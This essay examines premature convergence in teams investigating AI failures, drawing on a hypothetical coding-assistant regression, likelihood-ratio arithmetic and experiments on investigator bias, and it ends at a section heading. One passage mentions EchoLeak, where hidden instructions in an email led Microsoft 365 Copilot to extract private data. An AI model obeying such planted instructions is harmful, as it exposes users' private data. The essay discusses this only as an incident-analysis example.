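# Premature convergence in investigations of AI failures, and whether teams should keep a shared record of disconfirming evidence

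## The problem: a team that settles on a cause too early

When an AI system fails, several people usually investigate the cause together. Such a team can converge prematurely, which means it settles on one explanation before using the available evidence to test the others. Detectives, intelligence analysts and doctors knew about this problem long before there were AI systems to investigate, and researchers have built tools to counter it. One is a shared record where the team writes down the evidence against each explanation. Whether it would help people who investigate AI failures is an open question.

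### A bad week for a coding assistant

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, a language model that writes and edits software. On Monday the company rewrites the system prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of every session, and changes the request router, the software that decides which servers handle which requests. On Thursday it replaces the model with a newer version. By Friday afternoon many users are complaining that the assistant forgets what they asked for and breaks code that used to work. The engineers on duty connect the complaints to Thursday's change and start looking for what is wrong with the new model.

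They may be right, but a few of the complaints date from Tuesday and Wednesday, when the old model was still running, and nobody has gone back to read them.

The example is invented and, if anything, simpler than real cases. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced a similar run of complaints to three separate changes made on three different dates.

### How an investigation runs

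Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who keep large computer systems running, describes troubleshooting as a loop of observing the system, proposing causes, and testing them. Investigations of AI failures work in much the same way, with some extra difficulties.

An investigation starts with user reports. A good report states what the user expected, what happened instead and how to reproduce it. Complaints about a language model seldom include all of this, and because the quality of answers varies anyway, reports of a real decline can look like the usual complaints. The company may know very little at this point. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a public notice from 27 October, listed three affected components and "a potential issue" but gave no cause. If the damage is serious, Google advises teams to limit it before looking for the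 cause, and to save the logs for later. In the example, the company might restore Wednesday's model on Friday evening.

Then the team gathers traces, the step-by-step logs of what an AI system read, wrote and did during a task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need from a trace: the prompts, any outside text the system took in, its written-out reasoning, its actions, and the time and software version for each. The paper also calls for change logs, which show what the developer altered and when. Without this material, some questions can't be answered. The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data. Nobody can tell from the public information whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them and obeyed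 anyway. Traces are also kept for a limited time, if at all. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had arranged for no storage.

Next the engineers try to reproduce the fault. They need the same model version and settings, and often many attempts, because a request that fails once may succeed the next time.

The engineers can now propose explanations and test them. Google recommends starting with whatever changed last, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. This is sound advice, but it also leads Friday's engineers to suspect Thursday's model. A test can compare the logs with what an explanation predicts, or it can intervene. One kind of intervention is an ablation, in which the team removes one part of a system and runs it again to see what that part contributed. Here the engineers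 could undo the prompt, router and model changes one at a time, and resend the failing requests after each. They would still have to consider combinations, since, as Google warns, several factors may together cause a failure that none would cause alone. Three changes allow seven explanations (each alone, three pairs, all three), not counting causes outside the list, such as users bringing harder work.

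Finally, the team ships a fix, checks whether the problem goes away, and writes a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what will change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, records these stages. On 12 September the company announced that it had found the causes and was monitoring its fixes. Five days later it closed the incident and published the postmortem.

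"Incident" has a narrower meaning in policy than in that entry. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm, such as harm to health, infrastructure, rights or property, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". Engineers need a wider definition, in which an AI incident is any event where an AI system's behaviour caused harm, nearly did, or departed seriously from what its makers intended. The coding assistant's week of failures meets the last of these criteria.

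Developers do most of the investigating because they hold the logs. Users and companies that build on someone else's model can report failures, but they usually cannot see inside the system. Outside evaluators sometimes can. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, for example, examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Regulators get involved through reporting requirements. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice also asked for a "root cause analysis", but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one.

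Some of the investigators are now AI systems. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its engineers use its coding agent, Codex, to look into several possible causes of an incident at once. A month later it described workflows in which agents find the causes of slowdowns in ChatGPT, with an adversarial review of the diagnosis as one of the steps. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns*, reported 1,700 cases and 600 root causes. Slowness is easier to measure than bad answers, though. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, is more guarded. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* rated AI as superhuman at reading logs and traces but still weak at telling causation from correlation, which Friday's engineers also risk confusing.

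### Converging too early

Teams settle on a cause too early partly because their members are prone to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of an explanation they already hold. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) stresses that people do this without meaning to. An engineer who reads forty traces with the new model in mind as the cause probably does not realise, as a prosecutor would, that they are building a one-sided case.

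This can happen even when no one has a personal stake in the explanation. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and proposed other triplets to work out the rule behind them. People were likely to guess "successive even numbers" and then propose more successive even numbers, which the experimenter confirmed fit the rule. If the real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, they could have continued indefinitely without finding out that they were wrong. The engineers repeat the error if they send the failing requests through Thursday's model and count each failure as support for their explanation. Sending the same requests through Wednesday's model, with everything else unchanged, could show that they are wrong and would take no more effort.

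Premature convergence is a state of the team, and confirmation bias is only one possible reason for it. A team can also settle on a cause too early because a senior colleague sounds certain, or because it is late on a Friday and the router logs they would need to check belong to another department.

A similar error in medicine is called premature closure, in which a doctor accepts a diagnosis before fully verifying it. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) examines a case in which a whole team did this. A man of 44 came to hospital with a headache and difficulty finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy showed signs of vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels), so the doctors made that their provisional diagnosis and treated him with steroids and a second drug. He felt better, but his scans repeatedly got worse. Over the following months the doctors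 nevertheless became certain of the diagnosis, and four months after his first visit a second biopsy found an aggressive brain tumour. His improvement had misled them. Steroids ease the symptoms of many conditions, including tumours with swelling around them, so feeling better on steroids was poor evidence for vasculitis in particular. The team did have a shared written record, the patient's chart, but the provisional diagnosis came to be recorded as certain there too.

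A quick conclusion is not always premature. Suppose the engineers restore Wednesday's model, leave Monday's changes in place, and find that nearly all the failing requests now succeed. They then run Thursday's model with the old prompt and the old router, and nearly all the same requests fail. They can conclude within the hour that the new model caused the failures, and it would be pointless to make them keep looking.

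It is also fine to act on a guess. Bringing back Wednesday's model on Friday evening does not commit anyone to a belief about the cause. The danger is that on Sunday somebody takes a drop in complaints as proof that the guess was right, even though fewer people write code at weekends. A team that converges too early may still turn out to be right, but it will not know that it was lucky.

### What contrary evidence is worth

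The case for looking at evidence against an explanation comes down to some simple arithmetic. Take two of the candidates, the new router and the new model. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of seeing it if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true:

likelihood ratio = p(observation | router) ÷ p(observation | model)

Multiply the odds that held before the observation by this ratio, and the result is the odds that should hold after it.

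Suppose that after Friday's surge the team thinks the model is four times as likely as the router to be the cause. Another user then complains that the assistant has become forgetful. Such a complaint is about equally likely under both explanations, say 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at four to one. Fifty more complaints like it might look convincing, but they wouldn't change the odds either.

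Now somebody opens Tuesday's complaints and finds the same fault in the traces. If the router is to blame, the fault was likely to appear on Tuesday, say with probability 0.8. If a model that arrived on Thursday is to blame, the fault could appear on Tuesday only by coincidence, such as an unrelated bug with the same symptoms, say with probability 0.05. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16, so odds of 4 to 1 for the model become 4 to 1 for the router. If these were the only two candidates, the probability that the model is to blame would fall from 80% to 20%.

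Tuesday's traces are disconfirming evidence against the model explanation, meaning they are less likely if the explanation is true than if it is false. They are also diagnostic evidence, meaning they are much more likely under one explanation than under another and so help to choose between them. Nickerson points out that someone who asks only how well an observation fits the favoured explanation can't tell whether it is diagnostic. The experiments he reviews suggest that people often ask only that.

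The reason to look for contrary evidence is that people collect supporting evidence without prompting, and much of it fits rival explanations equally well. Contrary evidence isn't inherently stronger. An observation that the model explanation predicts and its rivals make very unlikely would shift the odds just as far in that explanation's favour.

The Tuesday traces don't settle the cause. The prompt and the router both changed on Monday, and the traces fit either explanation equally well (a ratio of 1). Only a further test, such as restoring the old prompt and leaving the router alone, can separate them. Friday's surge still needs explaining, and one possibility is that the new model made an existing fault worse.

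Google's chapter describes a real investigation in which one observation of this kind ruled out the team's theory. An application on Google's cloud service had slowed down nearly tenfold. A developer noticed that a certain type of database query had increased at the same time, which often means that a database lacks a suitable index, so the team began looking for the index to add. They then saw that images had slowed down too, which a missing index could not explain because the images did not come from the database. The cause was a security scanner that had set off an old bug and filled the database with thousands of needless access-control entries, which the application then checked on every request. The engineers had seen a small rise in database writes just before the slowdown but had dismissed it as a coincidence.

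### The proposal

Goyal and Fussell (2016), in *Effects of Sensemaking Translucence on Distributed Collaborative Analysis*, gave pairs of students a crime-solving tool with a window for hypotheses and, beside each one, fields for confirming and disconfirming evidence. The proposal is that a team investigating an AI failure should keep a similar shared record, a document or tool in which all members enter and see the possible explanations, with a place beside each for the evidence for and against it. In the example, the record would list Tuesday's complaints as evidence against the new model being the cause, where whoever was about to announce the cause could see them.

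A shared record of disconfirming evidence goes a step beyond what careful engineers already do. Google tells its staff to write down their ideas, tests and results, and suggests using a shared document or chat so that colleagues can keep up. But such notes are usually chronological. A contrary result can end up several pages in, not linked to any particular explanation, and readers can't easily see which explanations nobody has tried to refute. They can see those gaps in a record that has a place for contrary evidence.

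The proposal to keep a shared record of disconfirming evidence depends on three claims all being true. The first is that teams investigating AI failures settle on a cause too early, and do so often enough to matter. If most investigations go badly because logs are missing or the fault can't be reproduced, such a record would not address the main problem.

Another assumption is that a shared record of disconfirming evidence reduces premature convergence when people use it. They would have to fill it in while the question is still open, and change course because of what they find there. Writing down a guess can also make it look like a finding, as happened with the chart in Newman-Toker's case.

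The last is that AI investigations resemble the settings where researchers tested such records. The students in Goyal and Fussell's study had 50 minutes to identify one killer. An engineer, unlike a detective, can rerun the failed request with one part changed, and may find that the prompt and the router caused the failure together.

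## Police-file experiments: writing down the case against one's own suspect

In the simplest version of the proposal, one person working alone names the explanation they favour and then writes down why it might be wrong. Psychologists have tested this on people reading crime files, which suit the purpose because the experimenter decides what evidence exists and when the reader sees it.

### A shooting with an obvious suspect

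Barbara O'Brien, a law professor trained in psychology, built a mock police file for a series of experiments at the University of Michigan, some of them with the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth. *A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) gives the fullest description. The file covers the shooting of a man called Marks in his home and contains photographic line-ups, ballistics reports and interviews with 22 witnesses. The experimenters told participants that it came from a real case with the names changed.

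The early pages point to Bill Briggs. Marks had fired him some months before, and he has a minor criminal record and no alibi. A shop clerk hesitantly identifies him as the man who bought cigarettes three blocks away, fifteen minutes before the shooting. The other people with a motive, such as an ex-girlfriend, have alibis that check out.

The later evidence is mixed. Police find an unregistered gun of the right calibre in Briggs's flat, and the clerk picks him out a second time. But the shooting turns out to have happened about an hour later than the police had thought, so buying cigarettes nearby no longer means much, and some of the other alibis no longer cover the time of the shooting. The clerk remembers a goatee, which Briggs never wore. There is cocaine in the victim's bedroom. A man who doesn't look like Briggs tries to pawn things similar to those missing from the house. Marks's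 nephew has a gambling problem and stands to inherit half of a large fortune.

Accounts differ on how strong a suspect the nephew is. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a blog post about O'Brien and Ellsworth's work, calls him a stronger suspect than Briggs, while O'Brien calls him only plausible. This disagreement doesn't affect the experiments' results, because they compare groups who read the same file. If one group leans harder towards Briggs, the cause is the task they were given, not the evidence.

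O'Brien measured participants' bias against Briggs in several ways. A 36-item true-or-false test measured whether they remembered facts that incriminated Briggs better than facts that helped him. They picked the three most promising of 25 things the police might do next, eight of which were about Briggs. They also chose four of eight further reports to read, and explained what they made of four awkward items: the new time of the shooting, the goatee, the cocaine and the nephew's debts. The subtlest measure was a set of fourteen general statements that participants rated before and after reading the file. One was that a man angry about losing his job would cool off after a month if he had found another. Someone building a case against Briggs might come to doubt this without noticing.

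### Naming him, then arguing against him

In one experiment in *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, some participants stopped halfway through the file to say who they thought the killer was. Nearly all of them named the obvious suspect, and they still tended to suspect him after reading the later evidence. They also leaned further towards his guilt than participants who read the file without stopping.

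This complicates the case for a shared record, because the first thing people enter in one is a hypothesis. If merely stating a suspect makes a reader more attached to him, a form with a box for "suspected cause" could do some harm before anyone records evidence against that cause.

A second experiment tried two remedies. Some participants named their suspect and then wrote down why he might be innocent. They showed less bias on a range of measures, with results similar to those of people who had never named a suspect. Others named their suspect and then had to name two more, but they were as biased as people who had named only one. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, draw the same contrast from O'Brien's work and put the effect she found at about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a respectable size for a few minutes of writing.

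Arguing against a suspect helps when adding suspects doesn't, probably because a person can write "the nephew, the ex-girlfriend" in ten seconds without reconsidering the case against Briggs. To argue that Briggs is innocent, they have to go back to the clerk and the cigarettes and ask how much that evidence proved.

The difference matters for the design of a record. The engineers with the broken coding assistant could list the prompt, the router and a rush of harder requests under "other possible causes" and remain just as sure that Thursday's model had caused the failure. A better entry would require them to argue that the model did not cause it, which would be hard to do without reading Tuesday's complaints. They still need the list, because they can't roll back a change they haven't thought of, but writing it shouldn't count as challenging their leading explanation.

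*The Butler Did It, of Course!* suggested a similar practice for police, who would have to state disconfirming hypotheses "for the record" at set points in an investigation.

### Writing to persuade

People also write differently depending on who will judge the result. *A Recipe for Bias* reports two experiments on this, using the same file. In the first, all 123 students named a suspect halfway through, so the experiment could not measure the effect of naming one. Instead, it varied what the students expected to happen afterwards. One group expected other participants to rate how persuasively they argued their case. A second expected the experimenter to compare their conclusions with those of the real judge and jury, and a third expected a comparison of their methods with an expert's. A control group simply read the file.

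| What participants expected | Number | Reading of the four awkward items (−2 to 2) | Next steps aimed at Briggs (out of 3) | Shift in general opinions towards his guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 20 | −0.76 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| A check on their conclusion | 42 | −0.65 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| A check on their method | 33 | −0.57 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| A rating for persuasiveness | 28 | −0.16 | 1.54 | 0.25 |

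A negative score in the third column means that the awkward items made people less sure of Briggs's guilt. This happened in every group, but barely in the group that expected to persuade. A person who picked three next steps at random would choose 0.96 aimed at Briggs on average, so the first three groups hardly favoured steps aimed at him, but the group that expected to persuade did.

O'Brien repeated the experiment with 96 paid participants and promised a $50 gift certificate to whoever did best. This time nobody had to name a suspect. The persuaders again wanted the police to concentrate on Briggs, though the differences showed up on fewer measures.

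In neither experiment did students think more evenly when they expected to justify how they reached a decision, although earlier research had suggested they would. O'Brien warns against reading too much into this result, because the students may not have felt much was at stake in a chat with an undergraduate research assistant and, without training, may not have known what a good method looked like.

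Still, people in companies often write documents to show that they were right, and an engineer who fills in the record to convince a director that the rollback was right is in roughly the same position as the persuaders. It would be safer to keep the working record separate from the document that argues for a decision.

### Working investigators

Steve Charman, a legal psychologist at Florida International University (FIU), tested police officers rather than students and found that they too were biased, despite their training. Officers who believed a suspect was guilty tended to see additional evidence as more incriminating than it was, which strengthened their belief, according to FIU's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). Charman's team first gave officers DNA or eyewitness evidence that pointed towards the suspect, away from the suspect or neither way. The officers then judged ambiguous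 material: an alibi, a composite sketch, a handwriting comparison and an informant's tip. Their first impression predicted how they interpreted this material, which in turn predicted their final view.

Surprisingly, even officers who began with evidence of innocence thought the suspect guiltier after going through the ambiguous material. An early belief can't explain that shift. The sheer amount of vague evidence seems to push people towards believing the suspect is guilty, much as fifty more complaints might have swayed Friday's engineers.

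In other experiments, police recruits interpreted the same fact to suit their theory, either dismissing a witness because ten metres was too far to identify anyone or accepting the witness because ten metres was close enough to see what a person looks like. Experienced investigators under time pressure stuck more closely to their first beliefs, a finding relevant to outage investigations. After reading a case file, law students favoured incriminating lines of inquiry more when the crime was more serious, although an experiment on undergraduates found no effect of seriousness.

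Most of this research describes the problem. A search of the literature up to January 2020 found 30 papers on how people weigh the evidence in a criminal case as a whole, and only six described or tested a remedy.

### A less encouraging test

Lenz and colleagues ran the closest later test of O'Brien's remedy on police, with 293 current and future German officers. They used a real miscarriage of justice. In 2000 someone attacked two children in a park in Schiedam, in the Netherlands, and killed one of them. A man known as Kees B confessed and went to prison, and years later the real killer came forward.

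The officers read the early evidence and either named the likeliest suspect or sketched two scenarios for what had happened. Then they learned when Kees B had clocked out of work, which left him at most seven minutes to find the children, commit the crime and get away. Half the officers listed how the new evidence supported their first analysis, and the other half listed how it contradicted it. Everyone then proposed three next steps and rated Kees B's guilt from 0 to 100.

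The four groups' average guilt ratings differed little, all falling between 42 and 45. The data were nearly seven times as likely on the assumption that listing contradictions instead of support made no difference as on the assumption that it did. Officers with ties to a criminal investigation office, who one would hope would be best at this, rated the innocent man about nine points guiltier than the rest did.

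This result counts heavily against the idea, but the study isn't directly comparable to O'Brien's. In a pilot study, readers of the early evidence gave Kees B an average of 51, not clearly above the 41 they gave to some unknown person, so there may have been little conviction to undo. The timing also differed. O'Brien's participants argued against their suspect halfway through, before seeing the rest of the file, whereas the German officers did it with the exonerating evidence already in front of them. The exercise may work mainly by changing how people read later evidence. Lenz and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that one short instruction is too little to change a stubborn habit.

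Officers who had listed contradictions did propose more next steps that would test an assumption and fewer that would confirm one. For engineers, this could matter more than the ratings, since they can often run the next test within minutes and correct their opinion based on the result. The finding is shaky, though, because two coders agreed on only 56% of the steps they both classified by this measure, and the effect disappeared when the researchers analyzed only the 237 participants who had followed both sets of instructions.

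Other attempts have had similar results. Lenz and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who tried to falsify their verdict considered exonerating evidence more, yet saw the defendant as no less guilty than others did. Participants who only spelled out their reasoning showed the same pattern, which suggests that some of the benefit may come from writing carefully about anything. Eric Rassin, one of the paper's authors, had earlier reduced bias with a pen-and-paper exercise in which people rated how well each piece of evidence fitted different hypotheses, but a later study he co-wrote did not reproduce the effect.

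The experiments suggest that a writing task can change a person's judgement, or at least what they want to check next. In these experiments, explicitly telling people to argue against their main suspect has worked better than asking them for alternatives. None of the experiments tested teams, since each participant worked alone and no colleague had to read, answer or act on the counter-arguments.

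British police use decision logs to record and justify their choices in serious cases. Dando and Ormerod (2017) analysed a sample of these logs and found that senior officers considered more hypotheses early on than inexperienced officers did, and moved between hypotheses both early and late in the investigation. But all the officers kept logs, so the study can't show whether keeping one makes anyone more open-minded.

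One Dutch study suggests that a shared record could bias people who read it later. Dutch police sometimes bring in independent crime analysts to review a case and suggest scenarios that the investigators have missed. O'Brien recounts that analysts who knew the investigators' theory were more likely to reach a similar one than analysts who didn't, even though their job was to be objective. Likewise, an engineer from another department may be worse at checking Friday's diagnosis after reading "new model" at the top of the record than if they had started with the traces.

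## Pairs of investigators who share evidence and notes

The people who read O'Brien's police file worked alone, with all the evidence in front of them. In a team, each member usually sees only some of the evidence and hears about the rest from colleagues, who may leave things out or get them wrong. Since 2008, researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and elsewhere have studied how this affects an investigation by asking pairs of people at separate computers to identify a fictional serial killer.

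### One killer, two sets of files

The researchers based the task on real cases. *Scaling Collaboration over Data and People*, a funding proposal by Kiesler, Fussell and colleagues (2009), describes how police in North Carolina had a lot of information about a series of local murders but did not realise that one man, Henry Wallace, had committed them. Then a detective noticed that two women had been strangled within two weeks of each other and told colleagues, who looked for Wallace's palm print on a victim's car and found it.

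*Effects of Implicit Sharing in Collaborative Analysis* (Goyal, Leshed and colleagues, 2014) uses a later version of the task. Its 20 documents cover six unsolved murders, one open investigation, and 40 suspects and witnesses. A serial killer committed four of the old murders, and those four follow a similar pattern. Each partner gets three of the old cases, two of them the serial killer's, and about half of the file on the open case. Each has 13 documents in total, six of which the other partner also has.

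Twelve clues point to the killer. Both partners have four of them, and each partner has another four that the other can't see. The most important clue is in a witness report from the open case. That case isn't one of the serial killings, so a pair that dismisses it as irrelevant will miss the clue. The partners sit in separate cubicles, can communicate only by typed messages, and have an hour to name the killer.

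The task's difficulty depends on the tools. Kiesler and colleagues report that 25% of pairs solved an early version of the task, but 67% did when they had a diagram that combined both partners' data. In the 2014 version, about two thirds of participants named the right man.

In the early experiments, pairs did no better than people who worked alone with the same amount of material and comparable tools. In many cases they did worse, and they took longer. Kiesler and colleagues attribute this to the effort of coordination, since partners have to explain what they have found and agree on what it means. Putting a second engineer on a diagnosis adds the same work, and a company can't assume that the extra person will make the answer more reliable.

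### When both partners have everything

Balakrishnan, Fussell and Kiesler (2008), in *Do visualizations improve synchronous remote collaboration?*, divided the evidence between partners and varied their tools. Pairs with network diagrams, which show the connections in the evidence, all did better than pairs with only a spreadsheet. The best tool was a single diagram of all the evidence that both partners could work on, because it encouraged them to use it and to talk to each other. A shared diagram that they could only look at hindered them somewhat, and their success then depended even more on their messages. This is a reason to let everyone on a team edit its record, instead of having one engineer maintain a page for the others to read.

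*Pitfalls of information access with visualizations in remote collaborative analysis* (Balakrishnan et al., 2010) tested whether pairs also do better when both partners have all the evidence. Partners had either half the evidence each or all of it each, and they used a spreadsheet, private diagrams or a shared diagram, for six conditions in total. Diagrams again improved the analysis overall, but how much they helped depended on how much evidence each partner had. When both partners had all the evidence and used diagrams, their discussion flagged, and they considered fewer hypotheses and persisted with the wrong one.

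One plausible explanation is that people with half the files have to ask questions, and a question such as "did anyone see him on the bus?" can reveal a gap in a theory. People with all the files can work out a complete story without asking. If their partner has studied the same diagram and reached the same story, the agreement is reassuring but is weak evidence, because a misleading pattern in the diagram would have misled them both.

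Something similar happened on a much larger scale after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, when Reddit users tried to identify the bombers from public material. In *Designing Tools for Collaborative Sensemaking During Complex Crime Analysis*, Goyal (2017) recounts that once one user had implicated somebody, others looked for evidence that supported the accusation and ignored evidence that didn't, and they publicly accused the wrong person.

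The 2010 result should concern anyone designing a shared record, because such a record is meant to show everyone the same information. The pairs in that experiment shared documents and diagrams but had no particular place to put objections, so the result doesn't show that a record of disconfirming evidence would do harm. Still, as a precaution, the engineers with the broken coding assistant could each read a different batch of traces and write down what they think happened before they open the record.

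Kiesler and colleagues see two problems with having investigators work separately. Some patterns appear only when people combine their data. If three engineers each find two complaints from Tuesday, each may put them down to chance, whereas all six together would look suspicious. People may also keep tentative ideas to themselves for fear of being blamed for a false alarm. The time spent working separately should therefore be short, and the engineers should add their raw observations to the shared record as well as their conclusions.

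### Facts that only one person knows

Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and often fail to discuss facts that only some members have. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this in the 1980s using problems now called hidden profiles. In these problems, the facts that all members share point to one answer, but the facts scattered among them point to a better one, which the group would find if it pooled everything.

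Investigators discuss shared facts more than unshared ones partly because shared facts have more people who might mention them. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. In a pair, a fact that only one partner knows comes up 40% of the time, and a fact that both know comes up 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). In a team of six, a fact that everyone knows comes up about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶), but a fact that only one person knows still comes up 40% of the time. Larger teams therefore spend more of their discussion on common knowledge, even if nobody is biased or secretive.

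On Friday afternoon, all the engineers know about the new model and the surge in complaints. Perhaps only the person who answers support emails has seen Tuesday's complaints, and only one person in the infrastructure team knows that the new router sends some users to a different group of servers. Both facts support the router explanation, and either could easily go unmentioned in a half-hour call about the new model.

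A written record could help with this, because an entry stays visible after the conversation moves on. But somebody has to write the entry, and people often don't realise that what they know matters to others. Goyal and colleagues point to the case of Robert Pickton, who was convicted of six murders in British Columbia. The Vancouver police suspected a serial killer but did not tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, their partner in the investigation.

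### Sharing notes automatically

Goyal and colleagues tried to solve this problem by making sharing automatic. They had 34 pairs of students use a tool called SAVANT, which created a digital sticky note whenever a student highlighted a passage or marked a place on the map. For half the pairs, each note immediately appeared on the partner's screen too, and either partner could move it, link it to others or put it in a pile. For the other half, the notes stayed private. Partners in both groups could send each other messages.

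| | Notes shared automatically | Notes private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct clues recalled, per person | 3.47 | 2.11 | Yes |
| Different clues recalled, per pair | 4.71 | 3.11 | Borderline |
| Clues that both partners recalled | 2.23 | 1.11 | Not tested |
| Participants who named the killer | 62% | 74% | No |
| Words of chat, per pair | 783 | 949 | No |
| Rated usefulness of the notes (out of 5) | 4.22 | 2.90 | Yes |

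People who saw their partner's notes remembered more of the clues that incriminated the killer, but they were no more likely to name him. In the table, people with private notes named him more often, though with 34 people in each condition the difference could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with automatic sharing raising the success rate by ten percentage points or lowering it by more than thirty.

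The overlap in what partners remembered may help explain why better memory didn't lead to more solutions. With shared notes, the average pair recalled 1.6 more distinct clues, but the number of clues that both partners recalled also doubled. Goyal and colleagues suspect that pairs concentrated on clues they had already found instead of looking for gaps in what they knew. If so, automatic sharing passed facts between partners without changing the habit that Stasser and Titus described.

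The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about premature convergence. At the end, participants wrote down the clues they recalled that incriminated their suspect. Nobody counted the clues that pointed away from that suspect or recorded whether pairs had dropped a wrong theory, so a tool could have scored well on this measure without making people more open-minded.

The students rated the shared notes as much more useful than other students rated private ones, even though sharing didn't help them solve the case. If an AI company tried a shared record and asked its engineers whether they liked it, they could be just as enthusiastic even if their diagnoses hadn't improved. The extra notes didn't seem to burden the students, who reported slightly less workload than those with private notes, although this difference could be chance. Goyal and colleagues caution that in a larger investigation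 the volume of notes might outweigh the benefit of seeing them.

The researchers had meant the notes to contain insights, but some students copied out important passages, others recorded trains of thought, and one kept separate notes for the factual and emotional sides of the same case. A partner couldn't always tell whether a note reported what a witness had said or what someone had inferred from it. Goyal and colleagues proposed marking the difference and giving hypotheses their own formal place. *The CACHE study* had already tested a shared table of this kind on teams whose members began with similar or different beliefs. Goyal and Fussell later built an interface with a field for the evidence against each suspect.

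### Taking a colleague's word for it

When people do receive a teammate's notes, they tend to believe them. In *Teammate inaccuracy blindness*, Kang, Kane and Kiesler (2014) found that participants in the detective task often thought a remote colleague's inaccurate information was helpful. They then did worse than participants who had received only the raw data. Inaccuracy blindness means treating a teammate's information as sound regardless of its quality.

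This matters even for a colleague who is usually right. As calculated earlier, traces from Tuesday that show the fault favour the router over the new model by 16 to 1. Suppose, though, that the rest of the team never sees the traces, only a note in the record from a colleague who skimmed them: "same fault on Tuesday". If the fault is there, this colleague will write the note 90% of the time. If it isn't, they will still write it 40% of the time, because an ordinary bad answer can look like the fault. Then

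p(note | router) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

p(note | model) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4 ≈ 0.43

and the likelihood ratio is a little under 2. A team that began at four to one for the model should still think the model about twice as likely as the router. If it takes the note at face value, it will swing to four to one for the router.

Disconfirming evidence can also mislead a team, since a careless entry in the "against" column could make engineers give up a correct explanation. Linking the entry to the traces would help if someone reads them carefully, because that person could then see how strong the evidence is.

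Kane, Kiesler and Kang (2018), in *Inaccuracy Blindness in Collaboration Persists, even with an Evaluation Prompt*, tested a less demanding remedy, a prompt meant to make participants more sceptical of what a collaborator told them. It drew on a finding from 1970s social psychology that asking people to rate something on an evaluative scale could change how they looked at it. The prompt was partly successful in a first experiment, but in a second, larger one participants remained too trusting of inaccurate information. It is therefore doubtful that asking readers of a shared record to rate each entry's reliability would be enough.

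Adding another person proved a better safeguard. In their report to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, researchers on these studies said the biggest problem they had found was the influence of sloppy investigators. Teams generally ignored a bad adviser as long as they also had one detective who was both correct and articulate. The report recommends selecting at least one very effective team member, which is sensible but hard to do because nobody knows during an investigation who is correct. A team can more easily have two people read the same important traces separately and then compare notes. In the 2014 experiments, too, accurate information from an additional collaborator helped people overcome a colleague's mistakes.

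Other research also suggests that bad information does a lot of damage. Reeve's *Misleading a group to ineffectiveness* describes experiments on online groups solving a murder mystery, in which misleading information repeatedly led to the worst performance.

The extra person should probably join before the others have agreed. *The Cost of Collaboration* reports that people working in pairs gave less weight to other people's numerical estimates than people working alone did, apparently because pairs were more confident in their own estimates. If the same is true of diagnoses, two engineers who have convinced each other that the new model is to blame will be less receptive to a third than either would have been alone.

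### Notes condensed by an AI system

An investigation can produce more traces and notes than anyone has time to read, so teams may want a language model to summarise them. *Human-Agent Teaming on Intelligence Tasks*, a University of Maryland project that ran from 2020 to 2023, studied whether AI assistants would reduce or worsen inaccuracy blindness when one intelligence analyst hands work over to the next.

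*Developing HATIT* (Paletz, Kane and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on handovers. The researchers interviewed intelligence professionals, then built a handover task set in a fictional world, with 59 documents running to hundreds of pages. Some participants had help from Illuminate, a simple AI agent that summarised documents in a conversational style and sorted social media posts by topic. They had a more accurate idea of who on the team knew what than participants without the agent, but they also reported more frustration and time pressure.

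Knowing who knows what is useful in an incident. An engineer who starts work on Saturday morning and sees that one colleague has studied the router logs knows whom to ask about them. But this doesn't help the engineer judge whether that colleague read the logs correctly, which is where inaccuracy blindness causes harm. Paletz and colleagues ran the experiment before the release of ChatGPT, so the frustration may partly reflect a clumsy tool. Current models write far better summaries, which readers may be even less inclined to check.

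A summary also leaves things out. If a model condenses several hundred complaints into their main themes, it will include the surge after Thursday but may omit the few complaints from Tuesday. If everyone reads the same summary, nobody has separate facts to ask about, much like the pairs in the 2010 experiment who both had all the facts. The engineers could ask the model to list the complaints that don't fit the leading explanation, with a link to each trace, and have one person read a sample of the raw complaints before the summary.

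## An interface with a column for evidence against each hypothesis

In March 2008, police charged Demetrius Smith with murdering Robert Long. Long had been informing on his boss, Morales, who had a motive and an opportunity to kill him, but the police ignored Morales as a suspect. Smith served years in prison before he was exonerated. Goyal and Fussell open their paper with this case. They argue that the investigators should have collected evidence against their theory, and might have done so if they had noticed how much of their attention was going to one man. Their experiment tested a tool with a feature for each of these problems, and it is the closest anyone has come to testing the proposal for a shared record.

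### Two additions to a shared workspace

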